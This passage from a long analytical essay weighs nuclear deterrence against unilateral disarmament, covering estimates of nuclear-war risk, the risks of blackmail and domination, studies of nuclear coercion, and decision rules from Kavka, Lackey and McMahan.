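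Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* gives an estimate closer to the superpower conflict. The forecasting website recruited professional forecasters after Russia invaded Ukraine, and they put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022 at 0.35%. They thought this was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

The table converts the main estimates to yearly chances, treating the 2024 survey as covering 21 years.

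| Estimate | What it counts | Yearly chance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, reported by Particle.news | Nuclear war | 2% | None given |
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | About 1% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% | Not included here |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths, any countries | 0.24% | 0.05% to 1% |
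| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths, any countries | 0.05% | 0.007% to 0.11% |

The central estimates run from about 1.5% to 45% over 30 years, which puts the yearly risk on both sides of 0.23%, the level at which Lackey's ratio would decide the question. The experts' median is almost exactly at that level, but it includes wars between India and Pakistan, on the Korean peninsula and elsewhere. The experts thought there was roughly a 20% to 25% chance that a catastrophe, if it came, would come from a war between Russia and NATO, the conflict most like the one Lackey and McMahan wrote about, so the yearly risk from that conflict is only 0.05% or 0.06%.

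Nearly all the estimates are above Lackey's one in 10,000, though. If his comparison with driving is valid, deterrence is the greater risk, unless the death toll is much lower than he supposed.

### What the years without nuclear war show

McMahan's 30 years ended in 2016 without a nuclear war. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of that would have been only 4%, so the peace is strong evidence that the risk was lower. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between lower estimates, because the chance of 30 peaceful years is 74% if the risk is 1% a year and 97% if it is 0.1%.

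A longer record helps only a little in estimating the risk. Hellman starts counting in 1955, when both superpowers had large arsenals. By the end of 2025, that made 71 years without nuclear war. Suppose someone had thought in 1955 that a yearly risk of 1% and a yearly risk of 0.1% were equally likely. After 71 years without nuclear war, that person should still give the 1% risk about one chance in three.

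Hellman argues that near misses contain information that a count of peaceful years leaves out. He compares each year to the toss of a coin that has always landed on tails, meaning no war. If it had fallen flat every time, there would be good reason to think it was heavily weighted towards tails. That reason is weaker because the coin teetered on its edge in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

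His other example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until one crashed in July 2000 after a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a tank. These failures were evidence, before the crash, that the perfect record was misleading.

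The analogy is imperfect because engineers can measure how often tyres burst and fuel leaks catch fire, but nobody can rerun the Cuban crisis to see how often it ends in war. A near miss may also show that the safeguards worked. When the officer on the submarine persuaded his captain to back down, that could have been luck, or it could have been the kind of check a second officer is meant to provide.

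The risk may also have varied widely from year to year. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. If so, long quiet periods are weak evidence about the next crisis, and the average yearly risk is a poor estimate of the risk in any particular year.

The peaceful end of the Cold War therefore does not show that keeping nuclear weapons was a reasonable gamble. A policy with a 26% chance of war will end in peace about three times in four. In Lackey's lottery with 100 prisoners, everyone usually survives, but this does not make a 1% risk of killing them all acceptable. According to James Scouras, American and Soviet leaders also misjudged the risks. They were preoccupied with a deliberate large-scale attack, but historical evidence released since then has shown that the actual risks and the most likely routes to nuclear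 use were quite different.

The decades of peace between the United States and the Soviet Union don't show whether disarming would have been better. The Soviet Union may have held back because it feared retaliation, in which case disarming would have been dangerous, or it may never have wanted to attack, in which case deterrence was unnecessary. Because the United States kept its weapons, peace was to be expected either way.

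### The chance of an attack on a disarmed country

Almost all of these estimates assume that the main powers have nuclear weapons, so they bear on *w*, the chance of a two-sided war, but not on *a*, the chance of an attack on a country that has disarmed alone. Williams and colleagues asked about 23 policies, and none was unilateral disarmament. The closest were smaller American steps, such as promising not to use nuclear weapons first or giving up the option of launching on warning of an attack. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* reports that participants thought a no-first-use policy relatively unimportant for reducing the risk, but this is little evidence about the effect of giving up the weapons altogether.

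The fault-tree model has the same gap. Barrett and his co-authors chose measures because they seemed unlikely to create the instability that critics expect from disarmament. Their result for lowered alert also assumes that the other side cannot tell when the alert is low and therefore still fears retaliation. A country that disarmed openly would lose that protection.

Bunn lists an attack on a non-nuclear state without a nuclear ally as one way leaders might deliberately use nuclear weapons, but he gives no probability for it. His best evidence concerns Ukraine, which in the 1990s gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory. He reports that in 2022 American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if a Ukrainian counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes former secretary of state Antony Blinken as worrying about even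 a rise "from 5 to 15 per cent" in the chance of Russian nuclear use.

These figures are far above the yearly chances in the table, and they count against the view that a disarmed country has little to fear. But they apply to a country already at war with a nuclear power, and the 50% depended on a threat to territory Russia considered its own. A disarmed United States would be an ocean away from the Soviet Union and much harder to defeat with conventional forces than Ukraine. Ukraine also had the support of nuclear-armed states, which may have lowered the risk.

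Better estimates of the chance of war under deterrence can't replace an estimate of the chance of a one-sided attack after disarmament, and none of the surveys included a question about that. Suppose the yearly chance of a two-sided war is 0.05%, or about 1.5% over 30 years. With Lackey's ratio, disarming then leads to fewer expected deaths if the chance of a one-sided attack over the same 30 years is below about 22%. McMahan would probably put that chance well below 22%, and Kenny's objector would probably put it far above.

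## Blackmail, domination and conventional war as costs of disarming

The Soviet Union might not have needed to attack a disarmed United States to get what it wanted. Kenny reasoned that a government launches a nuclear attack either to retaliate or to make a military or political gain. A disarmed country gives no cause to retaliate, and it can avoid the other kind of attack by conceding what the enemy wants. Kenny wrote that conceding would be "intolerably humiliating" but possible, and the Soviet Union itself had chosen to retreat in the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that the main danger of disarming is having to surrender to a mere threat.

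On this view the chance of attack and the chance of domination depend on each other. If American leaders would always give way, the Soviets would never have to strike, but any serious threat could end in domination. If American leaders would never give way, domination is unlikely, but the Soviets would have to choose between striking and backing down. Someone who thinks both chances are low has to explain why the Soviets would not make threats, or why they would drop them when the Americans refused.

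Kenny also set out the opposing calculation, which he did not accept. Suppose nuclear war is ten times as bad as domination, deterrence carries a 1% risk of war, and disarming makes domination "virtually certain". If domination counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.1 units with deterrence (0.01 × 10) and about one unit after disarming, or roughly ten times as much. If the chance of domination after disarming were 10%, the expected harm of the two policies would be equal.

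### From a threat to lasting control

Domination would take several steps. The Soviets would have to make a threat, and the Americans would have to give way, perhaps after a few nuclear strikes. The Soviets would then have to take and keep control, either by occupying the country or by installing a government that obeyed them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over 30 years there is a 50% chance of a serious threat, a 30% chance that the Americans give way if threatened, and a 40% chance that the Soviets then gain lasting control. The chance of lasting domination is then 6% (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4), compared with a 50% chance of blackmail.

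Outcomes short of lasting control also do harm. In the same example, there is a 9% chance that the Americans give way and the Soviets fail to keep control, possibly after years of occupation. The Soviets might also demand much less than control, such as the withdrawal of American troops from West Germany. Finland deferred to Moscow in foreign policy for decades after 1945 but kept its elections and market economy. If every such concession counts as domination, the probability of domination is higher but its average harm is lower.

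### Why McMahan counts coercive strikes as part of domination

McMahan counts coercive strikes as part of domination because he reserves the term "nuclear war" for a fairly extensive use of nuclear weapons that causes widespread destruction. He admits that if one or two strikes counted as nuclear war, his first four premises would presumably be false, including the premise that any nuclear war would be far worse than Soviet domination. He also thinks the United States could certainly defend its borders without nuclear weapons, so the Soviets could probably dominate it only by nuclear threats or strikes.

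McMahan's premise that disarming makes nuclear war less likely can depend on whether coercive nuclear strikes against a disarmed country count as nuclear war. Suppose deterrence carries a 2% chance of a two-sided nuclear war and disarming carries a 5% chance of coercive strikes. If those strikes count as nuclear war, disarming raises the chance of nuclear war from 2% to 5%. If they count as part of domination, disarming lowers it from 2% to almost nothing, although the same cities would be bombed.

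Classing the strikes as domination rather than war doesn't change the expected harm, as long as every death is counted once. McMahan accepts that the strikes make domination worse because they bring some of the evils of all-out war. His definition leads to an underestimate of the harm only if someone uses it to lower the probability of war and then assumes that domination involves no deaths.

His definition does not cover failed blackmail. If the Soviets destroyed two American cities and the Americans still refused to surrender, the deaths would not count as a cost of domination, because there would be no domination. Failed blackmail would belong under McMahan's premise about the other bad effects of disarming, but he concentrates on conventional war when defending that premise.

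### How a rise in the chance of domination reverses the result

If a one-sided attack counts as one unit of harm, a two-sided war counts as fifteen by Lackey's ratio. A 2% chance of a two-sided war under deterrence would then have an expected harm of 0.3 units, and a 5% chance of a one-sided attack after disarming would have an expected harm of 0.05 units. With these probabilities, disarming would reduce expected harm by 0.25 units, not counting the harm of domination.

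If disarming raises the chance of domination by 40 percentage points, this adds 0.4 × *S* to its expected harm, where *S* is the harm of domination. Deterrence is then better if 0.4 × *S* is greater than 0.25, so the break-even value of *S* is 0.625 units. Domination could therefore reverse the result even if it were less bad than a one-sided attack. The table shows the break-even values for smaller increases and converts them into lives, assuming that a one-sided attack kills 10 million people.

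| Rise in the chance of domination | Deterrence is better if domination is worse than | The same in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 12.5 units | 125 million |
| 5 points | 5 units | 50 million |
| 10 points | 2.5 units | 25 million |
| 40 points | 0.625 units | 6.25 million |

McMahan's condition is that disarming should not raise the chance of domination by significantly more than it lowers the chance of nuclear war. In this example, disarming lowers the chance of a two-sided war by two percentage points. If it also raises the chance of domination by two points, disarming is better unless domination is at least five sixths as bad as a two-sided war. That leaves McMahan a comfortable margin, but the margin shrinks quickly as the increase in the chance of domination gets larger.

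It also shrinks if war is less likely. The survey of nuclear experts gave a chance of war between Russia and NATO of roughly 1.5% over 30 years. With that figure in place of 2%, disarming saves 0.175 units, and a five-point rise in the chance of domination favours deterrence if domination is worse than 3.5 units. On any of these figures, a large rise in the chance of domination would undermine McMahan's case, so he has to show that blackmail would be unlikely or would usually fail.

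### Whether blackmail would follow

The argument for expecting blackmail is that once the United States has no nuclear weapons, the Soviets can threaten its cities without risking their own. An American president who refuses a demand might lose a city, while a Soviet leader whose bluff fails loses mostly prestige. If the president gives in, the Soviets learn that threats work and demand more. Kavka had this kind of process in mind when he wrote of nuclear blackmail leading to world domination.

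McMahan finds it arguable that Soviet military policy was mainly defensive, in which case American disarmament would not make blackmail much more likely. But he thinks it unwise to rely on this, and concedes that disarming might significantly increase the chance of both blackmail and domination. Kenny argues that a country's only real reason to make nuclear threats is to prevent such threats against itself. In 1979 and 1981, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised not to use nuclear weapons against countries that neither had them nor allowed them on their territory. Kenny would not rely on the promise alone, but he thinks keeping it was in the Soviet interest, because a devastated country would be worth little to the Soviet Union.

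That is a better argument against a large attack than against a threat. If the threat works, the Soviets get the country undamaged.

McMahan's main replies are that a nuclear threat or strike would almost certainly lead the United States to try to rearm, and that the Soviets, who could foresee this, would have to weigh a temporary advantage against a hostile, rearmed America. But the Soviets could make a ban on rearmament their first demand and send inspectors to enforce it. The replies are strongest if the United States could rebuild a small force quickly and in secret. That would be hard for a country that had disarmed openly and whose reactors and laboratories the Soviets would be watching.

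He also argues that the Soviets could not subdue the whole world at once. Other countries able to build nuclear weapons might do so out of fear, and the Soviets would then face many determined enemies instead of one. West Germany and Japan, for example, could have built them. More nuclear powers would make Soviet domination less likely but would also create new ways for a nuclear war to start, so anyone who uses this argument to lower the chance of domination also has to raise the chance of a war elsewhere.

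McMahan's argument was about American disarmament, so Britain and France could have kept their nuclear weapons. Those weapons would have made a bid for world domination more dangerous for the Soviet Union. It is much less clear that they would have protected the United States, since a British government would have had to risk London to defend New York.

A small ally that disarms can find protection more easily. According to an online summary, McMahan's *British nuclear weapons* (1981) called for Britain to disarm and rely on the United States to deter nuclear blackmail. A disarmed United States would have had no stronger ally to protect it.

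### Ruling a country that resists

McMahan argues that even successful blackmail would leave the Soviets with "predictably insurmountable problems" of control, because the United States was a large, populous country remarkably united in its hostility to Soviet communism.

Lackey supports this with Russell's 1915 essay on passive resistance. Russell thought the Germans would gain little by occupying a disarmed England. They might seize all the rent in the country, but workers, shopkeepers, manufacturers and scientists had almost no share in it. The losers would be the idle rich, who, he said, spent their rents on luxury, political corruption and shooting birds. England was worth having for its people's work, which an occupier could not easily take if they refused to cooperate.

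Lackey applies the argument to a power that wants to dominate a country, "not merely destroy" it. Resistance makes a country harder to run, so it should discourage a government that wants to run it much more than one that only wants a rival out of the way. The Soviets could have demanded that the United States leave Europe and stay disarmed, and labor strikes or guerrilla campaigns inside the United States would not have made that demand harder to enforce.

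Past occupations are also less reassuring than McMahan's word "insurmountable" suggests. The Soviet Union failed to control Afghanistan between 1979 and 1989, although Afghanistan was on its border and far smaller than the United States. But it controlled much of Eastern Europe for over forty years, against populations that often hated it, by working through local communist parties and sending in troops when those parties lost control, as in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Americans met very little resistance when they occupied Japan from 1945 to 1952, even though many Japanese had been willing to die fighting them during the war.

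The occupation of Japan may have depended on the emperor's cooperation and the occupier's intention to leave. Eastern Europe was next door to the Soviet army and had communist parties to build on. A Soviet government ruling 234 million Americans from the other side of the world would have had neither advantage, so long-term occupation does seem unlikely. Domination from a distance, through threats, is more plausible, and McMahan says less about it.

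### Conventional war in Europe

McMahan considers a greater chance of conventional war the strongest objection to his claim that the other costs of disarming are acceptable. He thinks the Soviets would be unlikely to invade the United States but might be bolder in Western Europe, where fear of escalation to all-out nuclear war had helped to restrain them. An essay in The New York Review of Books described a large conventional war as a European nightmare "second only in horror to a nuclear war". It added that Europe had relied on a mixture of nuclear and conventional forces to prevent both kinds of war, and that the campaign against nuclear war had obscured this purpose.

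McMahan's most important reply is that a country can deter an attack by making sure it would fail, without threatening to punish the attacker. Strategists call this "gain denial". It does not work against nuclear missiles, which nobody could reliably stop, but it can work against tanks. It can also be more credible than a threat of retaliation, because defending one's own territory carries less risk of escalation. McMahan points out that NATO's European members had a substantially larger combined economy than the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance. He thought that with American help they could build conventional forces "amply sufficient" to defeat an invasion.

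Economic strength would still have to be turned into military forces before the nuclear guarantee ended. Lackey feared that strengthening NATO's conventional forces might cost so much that insisting on it would indefinitely delay the removal of nuclear weapons from Europe, and he was not convinced that removing them required a build-up. In a note to *Immoral Risks*, he also argued that Britain and France had built their own nuclear forces because they did not base their security on the American deterrent. If he was right, Europe had less protection to lose than the objection suggests.

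The Soviets might have used small battlefield nuclear weapons to break through a conventional defence. McMahan denies that these would have given them a decisive advantage. His argument relies heavily on this claim, because an army that concentrates its forces to stop tanks is a better target for a nuclear weapon, and after American disarmament only Britain and France could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

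Many of McMahan's opponents said that a modern conventional war would be only slightly less terrible than a nuclear one. McMahan replies that, if so, the prospect of conventional war should deter an attacker almost as well. But a conventional war fought in Germany could have left Soviet cities intact, while American nuclear missiles would have destroyed them. Leaders also start conventional wars because they expect to win quickly, which is harder to expect of a nuclear war.

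If disarming makes a conventional war in Europe five percentage points more likely, and the war would kill 10 million people, the added expected harm is 0.05 units and the net benefit of disarming falls from 0.25 to 0.2. If the war would kill 40 million people, roughly as many as the Second World War killed in Europe, the added harm is 0.2 units and the net benefit is only 0.05. Deterrence would then be better if disarming also raised the chance of domination by five percentage points and domination were worse than a single one-sided attack.

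### Studies of nuclear coercion

Political scientists contrast deterrence with "compellence", the use of threats to make someone change what they are already doing. In January 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies of whether nuclear weapons help with compellence, and their findings seemed to conflict.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) concluded in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". They tested a widespread view, described in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, that resisting a demand is rarely worth suffering a nuclear attack, so a country with nuclear weapons should get its way more often, even if it never mentions them. They compared the success of threats made by countries with and without nuclear weapons. Their collection of threats covers 1918 to 2001, according to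 CNAS (2014), an American research organisation.

*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book, reports that of 210 threats, only ten were successful threats by countries with nuclear weapons. Those countries had a success rate of 20%, compared with 32% for countries without nuclear weapons. When only the country making the threat had nuclear weapons, the position the Soviets would have been in, the rate was 16%, compared with 33% for countries without them.

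These figures are evidence against the idea that a nuclear monopoly makes blackmail easy, but only weak evidence that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, because the sample is small. Ten successes in 50 threats are compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 33%, and the range should be wider because the 50 threats came from only 39 separate cases.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, describe the studies on the other side. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal studied 79 pairs of opponents in 36 international crises involving at least one nuclear-armed country. They found that a country was more likely to prevail if it had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not, and that the advantage weakened or disappeared when both had them. Matthew Kroenig studied 52 pairs in 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the side with more of them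 was more likely to prevail. A defender of Kroenig's result wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that it also holds in a sample of all states.

The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. A country can "prevail" in a crisis by protecting what it already has, which is deterrence and is weak evidence about blackmail. Beardsley and Asal's result applies more closely to a disarmed United States, but it concerns who comes out ahead, not whether a threat forces anyone to surrender.

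Success rates can also hide an advantage. Another contributor to Duck of Minerva imagined strong countries that demand 90% of whatever is in dispute and weak countries that demand 30%. If half the demands in each group succeed, the strong countries get three times as much on average with the same success rate. Countries with nuclear weapons may likewise have a good deal of power despite a low success rate if they make bolder demands. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* pointed out that ambitious or endangered countries are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which may distort the comparison. They added that some results may depend on arbitrary decisions about who counts as the challenger in a crisis such as the Cuban missile crisis.

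The largest problem with using the studies here is that they contain hardly any nuclear blackmail. Downes and Glaser found a nuclear threat in only six of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 50 cases, in 6% of Beardsley and Asal's and in 17% of Kroenig's. They also searched the record since 1945 for demands backed by an open or implied threat to use nuclear weapons, and found ten. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threats to Japan in 1945 and over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

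Eight of the ten threats had at least one nuclear-armed target. The exceptions are the threat to Japan and a veiled American warning to Egypt in 1973, which Downes and Glaser regard as a borderline case. The threat to Japan, the only clear one against a side without nuclear weapons, succeeded. But the United States had already destroyed Hiroshima, Japan was losing the war, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan the same week. Japan had also known nothing of the bomb until that week, and Downes and Glaser think surprise makes a threat more effective. A disarmed United States would already know about the Soviet arsenal, and would enter a dispute only if it cared enough to face the risk.

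A disarmed United States might also avoid disputes by making concessions before the Soviets asked for them, so no threat would appear in the record. Downes and Glaser doubt that this has happened much. They argue that concessions made out of fear of a nuclear threat would have to be large, so others would notice them, and they know of no examples. This is reassuring about the past, but the past includes no case of a country as powerful as the United States lacking nuclear weapons while its main rival had thousands.

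Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation of why nuclear threats fail is also less reassuring than their numbers. They argue that countries making threats rarely have much at stake, usually have conventional forces that could achieve the same goal, and would face an enormous international backlash if they used nuclear weapons. Only the backlash would clearly have restrained a Soviet government trying to dominate the United States. The stakes would have been as high as they could be. And if McMahan is right that the United States could defend its borders, the Soviets could not have achieved their goal with conventional forces, which would have given them a reason to turn to nuclear blackmail and made their threats more believable.

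The Americans would still have cared more about their independence than the Soviets did about ending it, and Downes and Glaser expect the side with more at stake to have an advantage. The evidence suggests that blackmail of a disarmed superpower would fail more often than Kenny's "virtually certain" implies. But it does not suggest that the chance of domination would rise by as little as two percentage points, because a 16% success rate would produce a larger rise if there were a 50% chance of serious threats.

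### Ukraine and South Africa

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer urged Ukraine to keep them as protection against Russia. Ukraine gave them up, and in 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The last warheads left the country in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Both attacks came within 30 years of Ukraine's disarmament, the period McMahan uses for the superpowers.

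Ukraine's case supports the conventional-war objection more than the fear of blackmail. Russia invaded with conventional forces, and its nuclear threats were mainly meant to keep other countries from intervening. They did not make Ukraine surrender, and it was still fighting when the war entered its fourth year in 2025, with a stronger army and territorial defence units of the kind McMahan recommended. But gain denial deters only attackers who expect the defence to succeed, and it failed to deter Russia in 2022 because Russian leaders did not believe that Ukraine could stop them.

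A disarmed United States would have had a larger economy than its rival and an ocean between them, while Ukraine had neither advantage over Russia. But the United States would have had fewer nuclear-armed friends than Ukraine, and none stronger than itself. Ukraine also never fully controlled the weapons it gave up, since Moscow held the launch codes. Keeping them might have deterred Russia, but only once Ukraine had worked out how to use them, and Russia might have acted before then.

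South Africa had built six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s. Its government planned to reveal them in a crisis to get Western help, and hardly expected to use them against an enemy. It dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, but President F. W. de Klerk announced this only in 1993. Nobody has since invaded South Africa or tried to blackmail it with nuclear weapons.

South Africa's disarmament is weak evidence about what would happen to a superpower. South Africa gave up its bombs after its main reason for having them had gone. A 1988 agreement provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola, and the Soviet Union, whose support for South Africa's enemies had worried it most, was collapsing. South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbour, and because it disarmed in secret, no rival could have planned around the change. Lackey and McMahan wanted the United States to disarm openly while the Soviet threat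 remained. Governments tend to give up nuclear weapons when they already feel safe, so we can infer little from a peaceful outcome about what would happen to a country that disarmed in the middle of a conflict.

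## Kavka's rule for choosing when the probabilities are unknown

The calculations so far have used probabilities that nobody knows. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war under deterrence range from about 1.5% to 45% over 30 years, and nobody has measured how likely Soviet domination would have been after unilateral disarmament. In "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice" (1980), Kavka asked how a utilitarian should choose without knowing such probabilities. A superpower that keeps deterrence runs a smaller risk of a graver disaster, nuclear war, while one that disarms alone runs a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. Kavka argued that neither expected value nor maximin, a rule that looks only at worst outcomes, suits this problem. He proposed another rule and concluded from it that deterrence is morally permissible.

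### Rankings without measurements

Kavka called this kind of choice "two-dimensional uncertainty". In the definition McMahan quotes, the chooser has no reliable figures for the outcomes' values or probabilities, but is confident about how to rank the outcomes on each. Someone might be sure that nuclear war is worse than Soviet rule, and that Soviet rule after disarming is more likely than nuclear war under deterrence, but have no idea how much worse or how much more likely.

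Someone who knows only the rankings can't tell which policy has the lower expected harm. For example, deterrence might carry a 5% chance of war and a 1% chance of domination, while disarming carries a 2% chance of war and a 30% chance of domination. If domination counts as 100 units of harm and war is ten times as bad, the expected harm is 51 units with deterrence (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 100) and 50 units after disarming (0.02 × 1,000 + 0.30 × 100), so disarming is slightly better. If war is only eight times as bad, the totals are 41 and 46, and deterrence is better, even though the rankings are the same.

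Maximin needs less information, because it requires a ranking of the outcomes but no probabilities. The chooser takes the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If nuclear war is impossible after disarming, the worst that can happen is domination, and maximin favours disarming. It would still favour disarming if the chance of war under deterrence were one in a billion and domination were certain to follow disarmament, which is very hard to accept. Sinnott-Armstrong (1990), in *The Ethics of the Bomb*, objects that people who compare only the worst and best cases overlook the crucial question of how likely each is.

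In the example above, both policies carry some chance of war, so their worst outcomes are the same and maximin ranks them equally. Reducing the 2% chance of war after disarming to one in a million would not change this, but reducing it to zero would make disarming the maximin choice.

### The Disaster Avoidance Principle

Kavka's alternative is the Disaster Avoidance Principle, under which one chooses the option with the lowest total probability of any disaster. Nuclear war and Soviet domination are both terrible, and this option gives the best chance of avoiding both. In the example, the total probability is 6% with deterrence and 32% after disarming, so the principle favours deterrence. The table compares the rules using the same probabilities.

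| Rule | Deterrence | Disarming alone | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster Avoidance Principle (total chance of disaster) | 6% | 32% | Deterrence |
| Expected value, if war is ten times as bad as domination | 51 units of harm | 50 units of harm | Disarming, narrowly |
| Expected value, if war is eight times as bad | 41 units of harm | 46 units of harm | Deterrence |
| Maximin (worst possible outcome) | War | War | Neither |

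Kavka's rule and expected value always agree when the disasters are equally bad. With these probabilities, they agree as long as war is less than about 9.7 times as bad as domination. The rule is therefore most plausible when the disasters are similarly bad, and least plausible for someone who thinks a nuclear war could end human history.

The rule can also favour a policy with a large risk of the worse disaster because its total risk of disaster is slightly lower. Suppose a third policy carries no chance of war and a 6.1% chance of domination. Deterrence carries a total risk of 6%, so Kavka's rule favours it, although the third policy would remove a 5% chance of nuclear war. Kavka could answer that the rule is only for people who lack these figures, and that anyone who has them should compare expected values. But a person who has only rankings might be in this situation without knowing it.

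Decision theorists have found similar problems with other cautious rules. The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that some precise versions of the precautionary principle, which gives priority to avoiding the worst outcomes, are inconsistent with other criteria for making decisions. Defenders replied that the principle was meant for cases where people cannot estimate the probabilities or compare the values. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to those cases.

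Kavka's rule also depends on what counts as a disaster. Suppose that 27 of the 30 percentage points assigned to domination after disarming represent something like Finland's deference to Moscow after 1945. If the chooser classes that outcome as bad but not disastrous, the total chance of disaster from disarming falls from 32% to 5%. Kavka's rule then favours disarming, even though the possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same. Expected value is less sensitive to this classification because a milder outcome counts as less harm.

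In his 1987 book, Kavka still allowed for cases in which nobody can reliably calculate expected values. He thought a great deal could be at stake in such cases if some possible outcomes were enormously worse than others. His defence of the intention to retaliate assumes that a comparison of harms and benefits substantially favours having it. Without reliable figures, he needs something like the Disaster Avoidance Principle to support that assumption.

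Kavka also disagreed with Lackey about how safe deterrence has to be. According to Kavka, Lackey held that nuclear retaliation would be so grave a wrong that a country may threaten it only if the threat is nearly certain to work. Kavka replied that the acceptable risk also depends on how bad an attack the threat prevents, so less than near certainty may be enough.

### Lackey's rules and the argument from dominance

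In "Missiles and Morals", Lackey argued that several rules for choosing under uncertainty, including maximin, favour disarming. If only lives count, the worst outcome of deterrence is a two-sided war and the worst outcome of disarming is a one-sided attack. Maximin then favours disarming, because Lackey put the death toll of the two-sided war at fifteen times that of the one-sided attack.

Lackey's ratio also changes the expected values in the example. If the 2% chance of war after disarming is a chance of a one-sided attack, and such an attack is a fifteenth as bad as a two-sided war, the expected harm of disarming falls from 50 units to about 31. Disarming is then clearly better than deterrence, which has an expected harm of 51. The totals under Kavka's rule stay at 6% and 32%, because an attack that kills 10 million people also counts as a disaster.

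The dominance rule seems to support disarming even more strongly. One option dominates another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in at least one case. If the Soviets attack, a disarmed United States suffers a one-sided attack, which is less terrible for the world than a two-sided war. If they do not attack, there is peace under either policy. Disarming therefore seems to dominate staying armed.

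Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the choice does not affect which case occurs, and the purpose of deterrence is to make an attack less likely. The dominance argument for disarmament would also show that nobody should lock a door. If a burglar breaks in, the owner has to replace a broken lock as well as the stolen goods, and if no burglar comes, the lock was a waste of money. This reasoning ignores the lock's effect on whether a burglar tries to break in. The argument for disarmament also leaves out blackmail. If the Soviets make a demand, a country with nuclear weapons may be better able to refuse it, so disarming is not at least as good in every case.

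Maximin doesn't depend on the assumption that Soviet behaviour is independent of American policy, but only because it ignores probabilities. Lackey's argument from expected deaths is therefore his most persuasive, although it requires probability estimates that Kavka thought nobody could make reliably.

### McMahan's objection

Kavka assumed that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarming. McMahan doubts this, but he mainly objects that the assumption would not be enough even if true. Each policy carries a risk of both disasters, and Kavka's assumption compares only one risk from each. McMahan argues that Kavka must also assume that war after disarming is at least as likely as domination under deterrence.

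Let *w* and *s* be the chances of war and domination under deterrence, and *w*′ and *s*′ the chances after disarming. Deterrence has the lower total risk when

*w* + *s* < *w*′ + *s*′

Kavka assumes that *w* is less than *s*′. If *s* is also no greater than *w*′, the inequality must hold. If *s* is greater than *w*′, it depends on whether the gap *s*′ − *w* is larger than the gap *s* − *w*′. The chooser cannot know this without measuring the gaps, which is impossible under two-dimensional uncertainty.

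The next table gives an invented case in which Kavka's first assumption is true and the second is false.

| | War | Domination | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 5% | 6% | 11% |
| Disarming alone | 1% | 8% | 9% |

War under deterrence (5%) is less likely than domination after disarming (8%), as Kavka assumed. But war after disarming (1%) is less likely than domination under deterrence (6%), and disarming has the lower total probability of war or domination (9% against 11%), so Kavka's rule favours disarming.

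McMahan thinks the second assumption could easily be false. He thinks war would be very unlikely after disarming. He concedes that domination is unlikely under deterrence, but points out that even the most ardent supporters of deterrence did not treat the chance as negligible. They argued that seemingly minor weaknesses in the American position could give the Soviets a psychological advantage and let them force a surrender. That warning is hard to reconcile with confidence that domination under deterrence is less likely than war after disarming.

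Kavka could reply that people can sometimes rank total risks without ranking each part. A traveller may be sure that driving over a mountain pass in a snowstorm is more dangerous than taking the train, without comparing the chances of each kind of accident. If domination after disarming is very likely and the other three chances are all small, deterrence plainly has the lower total, however the small chances rank against one another. In the first example, if the chance of war after disarming fell from 2% to 0.5%, below the 1% chance of domination under deterrence, the total risk would still be lower under deterrence, at 6% compared with 30.5% after disarming.

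McMahan's objection is therefore strongest if domination after disarming is fairly unlikely. His arguments about blackmail and Soviet control are meant to show that it is. If they succeed, the total risks of the two policies may be too close to rank with confidence. McMahan concludes that it is unclear whether Kavka's rule applies to the choice, or which policy it favours if it does. He thinks it at least as reasonable to use his own principle, which allows the chance of the lesser disaster to rise if the chance of the worse one falls by a similar amount.

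Both men admit that their principles have limits. Kavka concedes that if war is very likely under deterrence, "disaster avoidance is a rather forlorn hope", and making the disaster as small as possible matters much more. Suppose that deterrence carries an 80% chance of war and a 1% chance of domination, while disarming carries a 10% chance of war and a 75% chance of domination. Kavka's rule favours deterrence, because the total chance of disaster is 81% with deterrence and 85% with disarmament. But disaster is likely either way, so it makes sense to disarm, which would probably lead to domination, the lesser disaster.

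McMahan thinks the chance of war is significant, so he takes this concession as another reason to prefer his own principle. But a "significant" chance may still be far too low to make avoiding disaster a forlorn hope. Even at 45% over 30 years, the top of the range of published estimates, a country would have a better than even chance of avoiding war, and at 1.5% Kavka's concession doesn't apply.

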